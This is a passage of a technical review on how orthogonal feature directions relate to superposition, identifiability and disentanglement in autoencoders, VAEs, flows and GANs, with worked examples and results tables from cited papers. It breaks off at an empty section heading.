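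This is the best evidence here that making features more orthogonal improves editing, but it's narrow. The two weaker penalties made the edited answers less similar to the originals than no penalty did, and only the strongest made them more similar. A person's name also doesn't affect the arithmetic, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, so preserving the answer was not a demanding test. They also prove that the average error after an edit is at most a baseline plus a term that grows with the squared overlaps between features. The proof assumes the model reads each feature with its own direction, like the uncorrected readout above.

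### More features than dimensions

At most *d* directions can be mutually perpendicular in a network with *d* units. The same limit applies to oblique directions if every factor needs an exact linear readout, because corrected readouts exist for all the factors only if the directions are linearly independent. For example, three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero, so raising all three values by the same amount leaves the activity unchanged and no readout can detect it. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) makes the same point about control, using three concepts in two dimensions to show that changing one concept inevitably affects others.

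The limit is much higher if small errors are acceptable. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, calls two directions ε-almost orthogonal if the cosine of the angle between them is between −ε and ε. For ε = 0.1, the angle is between about 84 and 96 degrees. In 768 dimensions, for example, the direction with equal entries on every unit has a cosine of 0.036 with each of the 768 axes, so it can be added to them as an extra almost orthogonal direction.

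In 1993, Kainen and Kůrková discovered that the number of almost orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with the dimension, as *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) recounts. *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021) gives a later version of their result that guarantees at least exp(*n*ε²/2) directions in *n* dimensions. The numbers for language models depend heavily on size, though people often cite exponential growth as if it settled the matter. With ε = 0.1 and 12,288 dimensions, the width of GPT-3, the formula guarantees about 10²⁶ directions. With 768 dimensions it guarantees only 46, far fewer than the 768 perpendicular axes that exist. Luisto estimates that roughly 1,000 to 100,000 are achievable in 768 dimensions.

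But small overlaps add up. If 100 other features are active, each with a value of 1 and an overlap of 0.1 that is randomly positive or negative, their combined interference is typically about 0.1 × √100 = 1, as large as the signal from a feature with a value of 1. With four other active features, it would be only 0.2. Almost orthogonal directions are therefore useful mainly when few features are active at once.

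Even the best arrangement of this many features leaves some overlap. Miller and colleagues cite the Welch bound, which sets a minimum on the average overlap. Their dictionary had 65,536 features, and Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. If every feature has length one, the squared overlaps between a feature and all the others must add up to an average of at least 65,536/2,304 − 1, or about 27. Interference would swamp a linear readout of every feature. Their autoencoder avoids this by keeping only the 20 strongest features for each input and setting the rest to zero.

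Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Nelson Elhage and colleagues made the idea popular in 2022 with a toy model, which Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, restate as

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The vector x lists the features' values, h is the shorter list that encodes them, and x′ is the reconstruction of x. Each column of W is one feature's direction, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

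The smallest case has two features in one dimension, one at +1 and the other at −1, with no offsets. If only the first is active, with value 1, then h is 1. The first readout gives 1, and the second gives −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Both are correct, even though the directions are as far from perpendicular as possible. If both features are active with value 1, h is 0 and both are lost. When each feature is active 1 percent of the time, independently of the other, both are active in about one in 10,000 inputs. In the 2022 account, features can share space because they are rarely active, and ReLU removes most of the resulting interference.

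Huang and Hahn argue that whether features are active together matters more than how rare each one is. They trained the toy model on 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, and at most one feature in each group was active at a time. After training, features in the same group overlapped, but features in different groups, which could be active together, were always orthogonal.

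*Axiomatizing Neural Networks via Pursuit of Subspaces* (Yamaç, Duman and colleagues, 2026) explains a similar condition from signal processing. If at most *k* features are active at once, identifying any combination of them requires at least 2*k* dimensions, no matter how many features exist. To withstand noise, the code must also roughly preserve distances between different combinations. Yamaç and colleagues also call orthogonality necessary for stable projection, but that is too strong for two features in the simple linear case, where stability gets gradually worse as the angle between their directions shrinks. At 60 degrees, squared distances change by at most half, and the corrected readout raises the noise variance by only a third.

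### Overlap between features that occur together

Interference isn't always harmful. In the extreme case where *b* always equals *a*, reading with u gives *a*(1 + cos θ), a stronger version of the signal. The best readout then has less noise at 60 degrees (variance σ²/3) than at 90 degrees (σ²/2).

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found this effect with real text. The researchers recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of a Wikipedia dataset, and trained an autoencoder like the 2022 model to compress these lists. Related words had overlapping directions, so "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". The twelve months formed a circle, and no two of them were orthogonal. A linear decoder still explained 98 percent of the variance in the months.

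The autoencoder relied on context to reconstruct the word "Beatles". It reconstructed the word poorly in isolation, but the other words improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the test passages that contained "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", ReLU and a negative offset suppressed the false positive.

This use of context has a drawback. Prieto and colleagues note that, in the linear case, the interference no longer matches the signal if words co-occur differently in new text. Using context this way also depends on a shortage of dimensions. As they gave the autoencoder more dimensions, the months became nearly orthogonal, while the Roman numerals still overlapped. In a smaller experiment with 12 features, the directions became fully orthogonal once there were 12 dimensions.

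Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, turn this dependence on the data into a formula. The *effective interference* between two features is

overlap × how often both are active × the average product of their values when they are.

For example, if the product of two features' values averages 1 when they occur together, a pair with an overlap of 0.5 that occurs together once in 1,000 inputs has an effective interference of 0.0005. A pair with an overlap of only 0.05 that occurs together in half of inputs has an effective interference of 0.025, which is 50 times as much, although a measure based on angles alone would rank the first pair higher.

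Costa and Tolooshams trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activity from the language model Pythia-160M. During training, the total squared overlap between features rose, while the squared effective interference fell from its peak. In the most restricted design, which used the same directions for reading and reconstruction, features that were often active together moved towards right angles. With separate reading weights, the reconstruction directions of such features often overlapped, but each feature's reading weights were nearly perpendicular to the directions of the others. These weights work like the corrected readout w. An autoencoder can evidently learn that correction by itself, at least approximately, which makes orthogonal features less necessary.

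Two features' contributions reinforce each other in the reconstruction when their effective interference is positive, and partly cancel when it is negative. The sign doesn't show whether the overlap makes the reconstruction more accurate or changes the model's behaviour. The measure also applies to the features an autoencoder finds, which may not be the factors that produced the data.

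## Whether orthogonal effects on the data reveal the true factors

A network that trains on unlabelled images has to infer the factors from the images alone. The factors are *identifiable* if this is possible in principle, apart from harmless changes such as reordering them or measuring one on a different scale. The traditional approach is to assume that the factors are independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this assumption to recover sources from linear mixtures, such as several voices picked up by several microphones, as long as at most one source follows a bell curve. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence is generally not enough to identify the sources when the mixing is nonlinear.

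### Why independence is not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of this result for disentanglement. Take any two or more independent factors with a probability density. There are infinitely many ways to scramble them so that every scrambled factor depends on all the original ones, yet the scrambled set has exactly the same distribution as the original. The construction has four steps:

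1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile, which makes every factor uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard bell curve.
3. Rotate the result by an angle that mixes all the factors. Independent standard Gaussian variables are still independent standard Gaussians after any rotation.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

Suppose an image shows a disc whose horizontal position and brightness are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the position is 0.5 and the brightness is 0.84, the bell-curve values are 0 and 1. A 45-degree rotation turns them into −0.71 and 0.71, which step 4 converts to 0.24 and 0.76. If the disc then dims to a brightness of 0.5 without moving, both scrambled values become 0.5, so changing one true factor has changed both scrambled factors.

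A second decoder could take the scrambled factors, unscramble them and draw the same disc. It would produce the same images as the first decoder, equally often, so we can't tell from the images which decoder made them. A representation that is disentangled with respect to one decoder is entangled with respect to the other. The original proof covers independent factors, and Kumar and Poole (2020) extended it to correlated ones in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*.

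The theorem is about arbitrary decoders. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure the theorem doesn't account for, and that some models may naturally learn the true factors rather than the scrambled ones. Learning the true factors still requires assumptions, called inductive biases, about both the method and the data.

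The biases built into existing methods were not strong enough to make the methods reliable. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods on seven datasets, with six settings for each method and 50 random starting points for each setting. The random start and the settings seemed to affect disentanglement more than the choice of method. They also found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

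### Orthogonal effects as the extra assumption

One possible assumption is that each factor changes the output in a direction perpendicular to the effects of the others, so that the columns of the decoder Jacobian are orthogonal. In 2021 Gresele and colleagues proposed this under the name *independent mechanism analysis*. The idea is that the ways in which factors act on the data should be unrelated, which is different from the factors' values being unrelated. Their penalty for violating it is

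(sum of the logarithms of the columns' lengths) − (logarithm of the volume the columns span).

The volume equals the product of the lengths when the columns are perpendicular and is smaller otherwise, so the penalty is zero only for perpendicular columns. For two columns at an angle θ, the penalty is −log(sin θ). The three-pixel decoder from earlier, whose columns are 60 degrees apart, has a penalty of 0.14. Unlike the averaged score for that decoder, the penalty doesn't depend on the columns' lengths.

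The assumption can rule out a scrambled decoder. If the original decoder in the disc example outputs just the position and the brightness instead of an image, its columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1) everywhere. The scrambled decoder's columns are only about 62 degrees apart at a position of 0.5 and a brightness of 0.84. But they are perpendicular when both values are 0.5, so the assumption has to hold at every point to be useful.

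### What a diagonal posterior does in a linear VAE

VAEs tend to develop perpendicular columns even without this penalty because of the form of their posterior, the encoder's distribution over plausible latent values for each input. Most VAEs use a Gaussian posterior with a diagonal covariance matrix, so the encoder can give each latent variable its own uncertainty but can't make the variables' errors correlated. Engineers chose this form mainly because it requires little computation.

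Suppose two independent standard Gaussian variables generate the data through a linear decoder W with columns (2, 0) and (0, 1), plus noise of variance 1. Without the noise, the outputs have variances of 4 and 1. Rotating the latent variables and changing W to compensate leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so matching that distribution alone can't determine which rotation is correct.

The exact posterior depends on the rotation. When the noise has variance 1, the inverse of the posterior covariance matrix is I + WᵀW, where I is the identity matrix. Without rotation, this inverse has rows (5, 0) and (0, 2), so the posterior covariance is diagonal, with variances of 0.2 and 0.5, and a diagonal encoder can match it. After a 45-degree rotation, the rows are (3.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 3.5), and the two latent variables are correlated in the posterior. The best diagonal posterior misses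 this correlation, which worsens the training objective by about 0.15 bits per example. This penalty disappears only at multiples of 90 degrees, so the best solution is unique except for the order and signs of the latent variables. An encoder with a full covariance matrix can match the exact posterior at every angle, so the training objective doesn't favor any of them.

If both variances are 1, the matrix I + WᵀW has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) at every angle, so a diagonal posterior is always exact and the rotation is again arbitrary. Columns of equal length stay perpendicular under rotation, so penalizing the angle between them wouldn't determine the rotation either. The linear theorem in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* excludes this case by requiring distinct singular values, which here are the square roots of the two variances.

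Even with variances of 4 and 1, the VAE recovers the axes that principal component analysis would find. If the data came from factors with columns (2, 1)/√2 and (−2, 1)/√2, the VAE would still recover (2, 0) and (0, 1). Carl Allen's *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* argues that this is not a failure of identification, because Gaussian data contain no information about the original choice of axes. That is correct, but it does not help someone who wants the factors that generated the data.

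Kumar and Poole tested whether the solution is unique. They generated 4,000 points from two latent variables, using a matrix with columns of length 2 and 1, and passed the result through a nonlinear function. They then trained VAEs many times and measured the rotation between the true and inferred latent variables. With a diagonal covariance, the runs converged on a single solution as the training objective improved.

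### The mechanism in nonlinear decoders

A nonlinear decoder has a different Jacobian at each point. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) explained why the noise that a VAE adds to its latent variables should still make training favour Jacobians with perpendicular columns.

Near a given point, noise with variance σ₁² in the first latent variable and σ₂² in the second causes an average squared error in the output of

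(length of column 1)² × σ₁² + (length of column 2)² × σ₂².

The VAE can't set the noise to zero, because its objective penalises precise latent values. For the variables the decoder uses, holding that penalty fixed roughly fixes the product of the noise variances. Suppose the product has to be 0.01. With columns of length 2 and 1, noise variances of 0.05 for the first variable and 0.2 for the second minimise the total error, which is 0.4. A 45-degree rotation makes both squared lengths 2.5. The best variances are then 0.1 each, and the error rises to 0.5.

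In general, the smallest achievable error depends on the product of the columns' lengths. Rotating the latent space preserves the volume that the columns span. By Hadamard's inequality, the product of the lengths is at least this volume, and equals it only when the columns are perpendicular. This also explains the failure with equal variances, since two perpendicular columns of length 1 give an error of 0.2 at every rotation.

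Rolínek and colleagues proved, for a simplified problem, that every minimum has perpendicular columns. They replaced the decoder with its linear approximation around each data point, took the logarithm of the noise error, and held the rest of the objective fixed. They also optimised the rotation at each data point directly, whereas a real network must produce all these local rotations with one set of weights. Finally, they assumed that each latent variable is either nearly noise-free or ignored by the decoder. This last assumption looks safe because the resulting formula for the penalty stayed within 3 percent of the true value for at least 90 percent of training in all their tests.

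Kumar and Poole reached a similar conclusion from the posterior. For Gaussian outputs with unit variance, they approximated the best posterior covariance as

Σ = (I + JᵀJ/β)⁻¹,

where J is the decoder Jacobian and β is the weight on the VAE's penalty for latent values that stray from a standard bell curve. A VAE with an adjustable weight of this kind is called a β-VAE. The entries of JᵀJ off the diagonal are the dot products between columns, so a diagonal Σ goes with perpendicular columns. The approximation drops higher-order terms in the expansion of the data's log-probability and the second derivatives of the decoder, and it works best when β is small. On images of handwritten digits, a covariance matrix with blocks of two or three latent variables often produced matching blocks in JᵀJ.

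### An exact identity and two conditions

*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* replaces the approximation with an exact formula for the best Gaussian posterior. If the outputs have noise variance σ², it is

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βσ²) × average of [JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH].

Here x − d(z) is the difference between the input and the decoder's output, H contains the decoder's second derivatives, and the average is over the encoder's distribution of latent values for x.

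The formula is exact, but a diagonal posterior doesn't force JᵀJ to be diagonal. If the encoder can use only diagonal matrices, the best one makes the two sides agree only on the diagonal. In the linear example rotated by 45 degrees, the best diagonal posterior gives Σ⁻¹ diagonal entries of 3.5, while the right-hand side has the same diagonal but also has off-diagonal entries of −1.5. This mismatch lowers the objective, which pushes the decoder towards perpendicular columns. Even when the two sides agree completely, the formula constrains only an average. Dot products of opposite sign at different points can cancel, and so can the Jacobian and second-derivative terms.

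The paper also identifies two conditions that a decoder must meet for the data's density to split into independent factors, as its definition of disentanglement requires:

- **C1:** The columns of the Jacobian are perpendicular at almost every point.
- **C2:** The length of each column depends only on its own latent variable.

Allen proves that, for independent latent variables and a suitably smooth and invertible decoder, these conditions hold if and only if the density factorises this way. Allen also proves an identifiability result: if the true and learned decoders both meet the conditions and produce the same density from standard Gaussian latent variables, they have the same factors except for order and sign. This result also requires a nonlinear counterpart of unequal variances.

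The link from VAE training to C1 and C2 is weaker. Allen proves that C1 follows, and C2 follows to a first approximation, if both terms inside the average are diagonal at each point near the encoder's estimate, but training encourages them to be diagonal only on average. The paper suggests that this may be why VAEs disentangle inconsistently, and that raising β helps because it widens the posteriors, so that training encourages diagonal terms over more of the latent space.

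The two conditions are also restrictive. Once each latent variable is put on a suitable scale, they let the decoder bend the latent space but not stretch it, as one can roll a sheet of paper into a cylinder. Such a decoder cannot map the latent space onto a patch of a sphere. For example, latitude and longitude have perpendicular effects on a position on the globe, but they violate C2 because a degree of longitude covers less distance near the poles.

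### A theorem without independence

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) allows the factors to be dependent and the column lengths to vary freely. Its theorem for dependent factors has three main premises.

The columns of the decoder's Jacobian must be orthogonal at every point, meaning that each factor's effect on the data is perpendicular to the effects of all the others. This applies to the true decoder and to any alternative the learner might consider.

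**No purely joint variation.** Any two decoders that produce the same data each have a set of perpendicular directions at every point, and a rotation relates the two sets. If this rotation stays constant, to every order of derivative, when the factors vary one at a time from some point, it must also stay constant when they vary together. A rotation by an angle of u₁ × u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the factors' values, would break this rule at (0, 0), because the angle stays at zero when either factor changes alone but not when both change.

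Each factor has a limited range, and the factors have essentially factorised support, so every combination of values is possible. In Simon and colleagues' example, altitude and temperature are correlated, but a heated room on a mountain is still possible.

The proof uses the edges of the factors' ranges. If every combination of factor values is possible, the space of factors can be rescaled into a square, or a cube in higher dimensions. A smooth, invertible change from one set of factors to another must take corners to corners and edges to edges. With perpendicular columns, the rotation between the two decoders can therefore only relabel the axes or flip their signs along each edge. So at a corner, the rotation is constant in each factor separately, and the second premise makes it constant in all of them jointly. Because the decoders are assumed to be real-analytic, their derivatives at one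 point determine them everywhere, so the rotation is constant throughout. The learned factors are therefore the true ones, up to order and rescaling.

A second version of the theorem assumes that the factors are independent. Their ranges can then be unlimited if the decoder behaves well at the extremes. The argument then leaves one fixed rotation undetermined. As in linear ICA, at most one factor may be Gaussian, because independent Gaussians of equal variance are still independent after a rotation. Two independent uniform factors of equal variance become dependent when rotated by 45 degrees, because their square of possible values turns into a diamond, where an extreme value of one rotated factor forces the other towards the middle.

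The rule against purely joint variation is the premise I would worry about most if I wanted to apply the theorem.

It is justified by the idea that separate factors have separate mechanisms. Nobody can check it by examining a single trained network, because it concerns pairs of decoders. It matters because perpendicular columns alone do not make independent factors identifiable, which Allen reports that Buchholz and colleagues proved in 2022. Real-analyticity is also a substantial restriction, since it excludes decoders built from ReLU units, which have kinks.

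Simon and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The theorem relies on suitable assumptions, so it is consistent with the result of Locatello and colleagues, who ruled out success only when such assumptions are absent.

### Cartesian and polar coordinates

The position of a ball on a field shows why perpendicular columns are not enough. In Cartesian coordinates, the factors are the distances x and y along two sides of the field, with columns (1, 0) and (0, 1). In polar coordinates, they are the distance r from a corner and the angle θ, and the position is (r cos θ, r sin θ). The columns are then

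(cos θ, sin θ) and (−r sin θ, r cos θ),

and their dot product is −r sin θ cos θ + r sin θ cos θ = 0. Both descriptions pass the test of orthogonality at every point except the corner itself.

C2 distinguishes x and y from r and θ because the column for θ has length r, which depends on the other factor. Simon and colleagues distinguish them by which combinations of values can occur. On a square field with 10-metre sides, every x can occur with every y. But the ball can be 12 metres from the corner along the diagonal and not along a side, so some combinations of r and θ are impossible. The theorem therefore selects x and y, even if the ball spends most of its time near one corner and x and y are correlated.

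The theorem selects different factors if the field has a different shape. Suppose the ball is always at a distance r between 1 and 2 metres from a post, and at an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees. Now every r can occur with every θ, but x and y can't both be 1.9, because the ball would be almost 2.7 metres away. The theorem therefore selects r and θ as the "true" factors, based only on where the ball can go. That seems reasonable if a robot arm that turns and extends moves the ball, but it would be wrong if two motors moved the ball along x and y and a curved fence kept it inside the region.

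### Angles between pixels and differences in meaning

For images, the dot product between two Jacobian columns compares changes pixel by pixel, and factors with different meanings need not change the pixels in perpendicular directions.

Brightness and width are clearly different factors in an image of a round, blurred spot on a black background, whose light falls off from the centre as a bell curve. But making the spot brighter adds light everywhere in it, and so does making it wider, though mostly away from the centre. The angle between the two effects is exactly 45 degrees, whatever the brightness and width. A decoder that had to keep its columns perpendicular could instead use the width and the product of brightness and width. Increasing the width while holding that product constant makes the spot both wider and dimmer, which few people would call a single factor.

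Angles also depend on how the data are measured. The columns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If someone records the second output in units half as large, the factors stay the same, but the columns become (1, 2) and (1, −2), which are about 127 degrees apart.

Simon and colleagues reply that orthogonality is a criterion for what counts as a concept, not a property that every dataset should have. This makes the theorem consistent, but it means the theorem identifies only the factors that fit the definition. Whether these are the factors people care about is a separate question for each kind of data.

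### Experiments that remove or add orthogonality

Several experiments compared models that favour perpendicular columns with otherwise similar models that don't. Some replaced the diagonal posterior of a β-VAE with one that has a full covariance matrix or one built with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that can represent much more complicated distributions. Another trained flows directly on the data, with and without the penalty from independent mechanism analysis.

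| Experiment | Score | Orthogonality favoured | Not favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolínek and colleagues: diagonal or full posterior, dSprites | adjusted MIG | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Same comparison, synthetic nonlinear data | adjusted MIG | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Simon and colleagues: diagonal or flow posterior, dSprites | DCI disentanglement | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Same comparison, 3D Shapes | DCI disentanglement | 0.53 | 0.18 |
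| Flows with or without the penalty, six independent factors | mean correlation with true factors | 0.96 | 0.71 |

On dSprites, a set of simple two-dimensional shapes, Rolínek and colleagues also measured how far the decoders were from having perpendicular columns. The distance was 0.76 with a diagonal posterior and 1.73 with a full one, close to the 1.86 of a random decoder. Allen likewise found that disentanglement and the diagonality of the derivative terms broadly rose with β for diagonal posteriors but showed no clear trend for full ones. On photographs of faces, JᵀJ was visibly diagonal for the latent variables in use, but the second-derivative term showed little structure. The evidence is therefore better for C1 than for C2.

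These results support the proposed mechanism, but the scores exaggerate how much is lost without it. MIG and DCI scores fall even under a harmless rotation of an orthogonal code, and the linear analysis predicts that a full posterior will rotate the code arbitrarily. The flow posterior also makes the encoder more flexible in general, so it changes more than the angles.

The flows are a cleaner test of whether independence is enough to recover the true factors. Their training pushes the latent variables towards independence, as a VAE's does, but flows trained without the penalty didn't recover the factors, even though they fit the data about as well as those trained with it. Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on data with three, six or nine factors, and the penalty helped whether the factors were independent or dependent. In the six-factor comparison, an ordinary VAE had a mean correlation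 of 0.82, which was higher than that of the flows without the penalty and lower than that of the flows with it.

The researchers generated all the data for these flow experiments with decoders whose columns were perpendicular, and made sure that every combination of factors could occur. The experiments show that training can find the factors under these conditions, but not how often real data meet them. Even with this data, recovery got worse with nine factors, because training sometimes got stuck at solutions where the latent space had folded over on itself. An extra penalty at the edges of the space reduced this problem but required some knowledge of the space's shape. Computing the full Jacobian at every training step also required too much computation for images.

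For images, the best evidence on reliability is still the study of 12,000 models. All of them used diagonal posteriors and so had the built-in preference for perpendicular columns, yet their disentanglement varied greatly from one random start to the next. Kumar and Poole suggest that some runs may have stopped short of the best solution, where the uniqueness results don't apply, or that the disentanglement scores and the limited data may partly explain the variation.

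## Training methods that enforce orthogonality

VAEs with diagonal posteriors favour latent variables with perpendicular effects on the output, but only as a by-product of their noise, and their results vary from run to run. Researchers can also impose orthogonality directly, either by adding a penalty to the training objective or by restricting what the network can learn. These methods may apply to the latent directions, the latent variables' effects on the output, the features over a dataset, or the weight changes for successive tasks, but making one of these orthogonal doesn't guarantee that the others will be.

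### Latent directions and subspaces

The simplest penalty applies to a matrix W whose columns should be perpendicular and have length one:

‖WᵀW − I‖²,

which is the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. The diagonal entries of WᵀW are the squared lengths of the columns, and the other entries are their dot products. For the columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the lengths are right but the dot product of 0.6 appears twice, so the penalty is 0.72. This is a soft penalty, because training weighs it against the model's other goals and some overlap usually remains.

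In *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021) list several versions of the penalty ‖WᵀW − I‖² for network weights. One drops the diagonal terms, so the columns can have any length. Another adds ‖WWᵀ − I‖², which pushes the rows to be orthonormal. The row and column penalties differ when the matrix isn't square. With three columns in two dimensions, for example, the column penalty can never fall below 1. Engineers introduced these penalties mainly to make training more stable or to improve generated images. A column of weights need not correspond to a factor, so orthogonal weights don't imply that the factors are separate.

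Shukla, Bhagat and colleagues (2019), in *PrOSe*, applied the same formula to latent codes. For photographs of faces, their encoder produces eight vectors of 64 numbers each, and each vector is meant to hold one attribute. The penalty pushes the eight vectors for an image to have length one, which puts each on a sphere, and to be perpendicular to one another. Training with the soft penalty alone converged slowly, so they added a hard constraint during training. Let Z be the matrix with the code vectors as columns, J the gradient of the loss with respect to Z, and τ the step size. The update is

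Z_new = (I + τA/2)⁻¹(I − τA/2)Z, where A = JZᵀ − ZJᵀ.

Because A is the negative of its transpose, the matrix in front of Z is a rotation. It changes where the vectors point but keeps their lengths and the angles between them.

Shukla and colleagues added this method to three existing models and tested how well a classifier could recover twelve facial attributes. The average precision rose from 80.3 to 83.0 percent in the first model, from 80.7 to 82.1 in the second and from 81.3 to 82.2 in the third. Precision fell for some attributes, such as "male", which went from 86.2 to 83.1 in the first model. On cartoon game characters, the average gains were 3.3 to 3.7 points.

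It isn't obvious why this penalty helps. The eight vectors occupy separate entries of the latent code, so the attributes' subspaces were already orthogonal. The penalty compares the vectors as if they shared one 64-dimensional space, which makes each depend on the others. If each vector had only two numbers, a hair code of (1, 0) would force the pose code to be (0, 1) or (0, −1). The restriction is much milder with 64 numbers, and it may help by discouraging two vectors from storing the same thing in the same way.

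In *Disentangled Representation Learning and Generation with Manifold Optimization*, Pandey, Schreurs and colleagues (2022) trained an autoencoder that projects each code onto the subspace spanned by the columns of a matrix U. A hard constraint, UᵀU = I, keeps these columns orthonormal throughout training. The loss adds the reconstruction error to the squared length of the part of the code that lies outside the subspace. Training alternates between ordinary updates to the network and rotation-like updates to U. It took only slightly longer than training a VAE, at 21.9 minutes rather than 19.8 for 1,000 passes through a set of handwritten digits. Their best version had the highest average MIG on three sets of computer-generated images with known factors.

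An orthonormal U doesn't determine the axes, because rotating its columns within the subspace leaves the loss unchanged. Pandey and colleagues choose the axes with principal component analysis at the end of training, so factors that cause equal variance in the code would remain ambiguous, as in the linear VAE. To encourage the axes to change the image in perpendicular directions as well, they add noise to the code and penalise the resulting change in the output. The average of JᵀJ, where J is now the decoder Jacobian, was close to diagonal along the axes they chose, but not along random ones. Users also have to choose the number of directions, ideally close to the number of true factors.

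Some methods reserve one subspace for a particular purpose and leave the rest for other variation. Skenderi and colleagues reserve one for a labelled task and train on pairs of images that differ in at least one factor. After a warm-up that trains only reconstruction, a rule selects the subspace in which the two images' codes differ most. One loss pushes the codes apart in that subspace and pulls them together in the others. A second loss keeps each subspace's code steady when the others change, and a third prevents the model from assigning every difference to the same subspace. The sparsity penalty described earlier makes the subspaces orthogonal, while the image pairs show which changes belong together. The method requires extra supervision and a loss with five terms to balance.

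Subspaces can be useful without being perpendicular. In *Learning Disentangled Representations via Independent Subspaces*, Awiszus, Ackermann and Rosenhahn (2019) trained an autoencoder on faces, with separate subspaces for the eyes, the eyebrows, the mouth, the rest of the face, and the background and hair together. They swapped one part of the code between two faces and penalised changes outside the matching region of the image. They also used a loss meant to make the subspaces statistically independent. When they removed both this loss and the layers that learned the subspaces, recombined faces had larger errors. The method needs a map of the facial regions only during training.

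*Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (Ziogas, Al Shehhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for sound that splits a recording into components with different frequencies before encoding it, and trains the network to push the components' codes towards orthogonality. On recorded speech, the models had higher DCI disentanglement than VAEs but lower modularity. The subspaces matched factors only when the factors had distinct frequency signatures, and results were worse when the initial split mixed the components. This suggests that the choice of components matters at least as much as making their codes orthogonal.

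### Effects on the output

Wei and colleagues penalise overlap between the columns of the Jacobian directly. If j₁, j₂ and so on are the columns, their loss is

the sum of (jᵢ · jₖ)² over all pairs with i ≠ k.

Computing every column at each training step would be slow, so the method estimates the loss from random changes to the latent variables. It moves each variable up or down by the same small amount, choosing the signs at random, and measures the squared length of the resulting change in the output. If the columns are perpendicular, this squared length is the same for every choice of signs, by Pythagoras's theorem. For the three-pixel decoder with columns (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), raising both variables changes the pixels in proportion to (1, 2, 1), with squared length 6. Raising one and lowering the other gives (1, 0, −1), with squared length 2. The variance of these two values is 4,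 twice the loss of 2, so reducing the variance reduces the loss.

The loss also falls if the columns get shorter. Halving every column's length cuts the loss to a sixteenth without changing the angles between them, so another part of the training has to keep the output responsive.

Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, had earlier penalised mixed second derivatives, which measure whether the effect of one latent variable depends on the value of another. Their loss for one output G is

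the sum of (∂²G/∂zᵢ∂zₖ)² over all pairs with i ≠ k.

The penalty is the largest such loss over all the outputs, estimated with two random sign patterns and about seven lines of code. It has little connection to orthogonality. The penalty is zero for every linear decoder, however much the decoder mixes the factors, so it is zero for the three-pixel decoder even though that decoder's columns are 60 degrees apart.

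Wei and colleagues' penalty does not always reduce the mixed derivatives, although they argue that it does so indirectly. In polar coordinates, for example, the effects of r and θ are perpendicular, but their mixed derivative is (−sin θ, cos θ), which always has length one.

Both groups tested their penalties on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The table gives results from Wei and colleagues. The first number in each cell measures how well one can tell from two images which latent variable changed (higher is better). The second is the Fréchet inception distance, which measures image quality (lower is better). SeFa extracts perpendicular directions from the first layer of a trained generator.

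| Images | Plain GAN | SeFa | Mixed-derivative penalty | Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes and outlines of shoes | 15.5 / 10.8 | 24.1 / 10.8 | 28.6 / 17.3 | 32.3 / 16.1 |
| One object, 12 latent variables | 27.2 / 3.8 | 58.4 / 3.8 | 71.3 / 6.1 | 76.9 / 4.9 |
| One object, 3 latent variables | 40.2 / 3.4 | 42.0 / 3.4 | 79.2 / 26.8 | 90.7 / 4.6 |
| Two objects, 12 latent variables | 25.5 / 5.5 | 30.9 / 5.5 | 42.9 / 7.1 | 48.8 / 10.7 |

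The Jacobian penalty had the best disentanglement score on all four datasets, but image quality was worse than for the plain GAN each time. Without retraining or loss of quality, SeFa achieved about half of the gain on shoes and 63 percent of it on the first set of single objects, but much less on the other two datasets. Wei and colleagues also found that their model disentangled better without the normalisation and activation steps in its first layer, so the penalty may not account for the whole improvement.

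The object images are computer-generated scenes with four or ten known factors. The shoe photographs are real, but nobody knows their true factors, and the score is higher when changes are easy to tell apart, whether or not they match a factor. For more varied photographs, the only evidence is examples. Both groups searched for directions in BigGAN, a generator trained on a large collection of photographs, and found some that rotated, enlarged or recoloured dogs and churches. Peebles and colleagues note that extreme enlargements of the dogs sometimes changed the background considerably.

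Peebles and colleagues also describe several failures. In the scenes with two objects, a single latent variable controlled both objects' colours, although the colours were independent. Neither penalty prevents this, because both compare pairs of latent variables and don't restrict what a single variable does. Applying the mixed-derivative penalty only to early layers sometimes made the penalty small without improving disentanglement. When the researchers added the penalty to an already trained generator, they had to increase its weight gradually because the generator could otherwise collapse.

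### Features over a dataset

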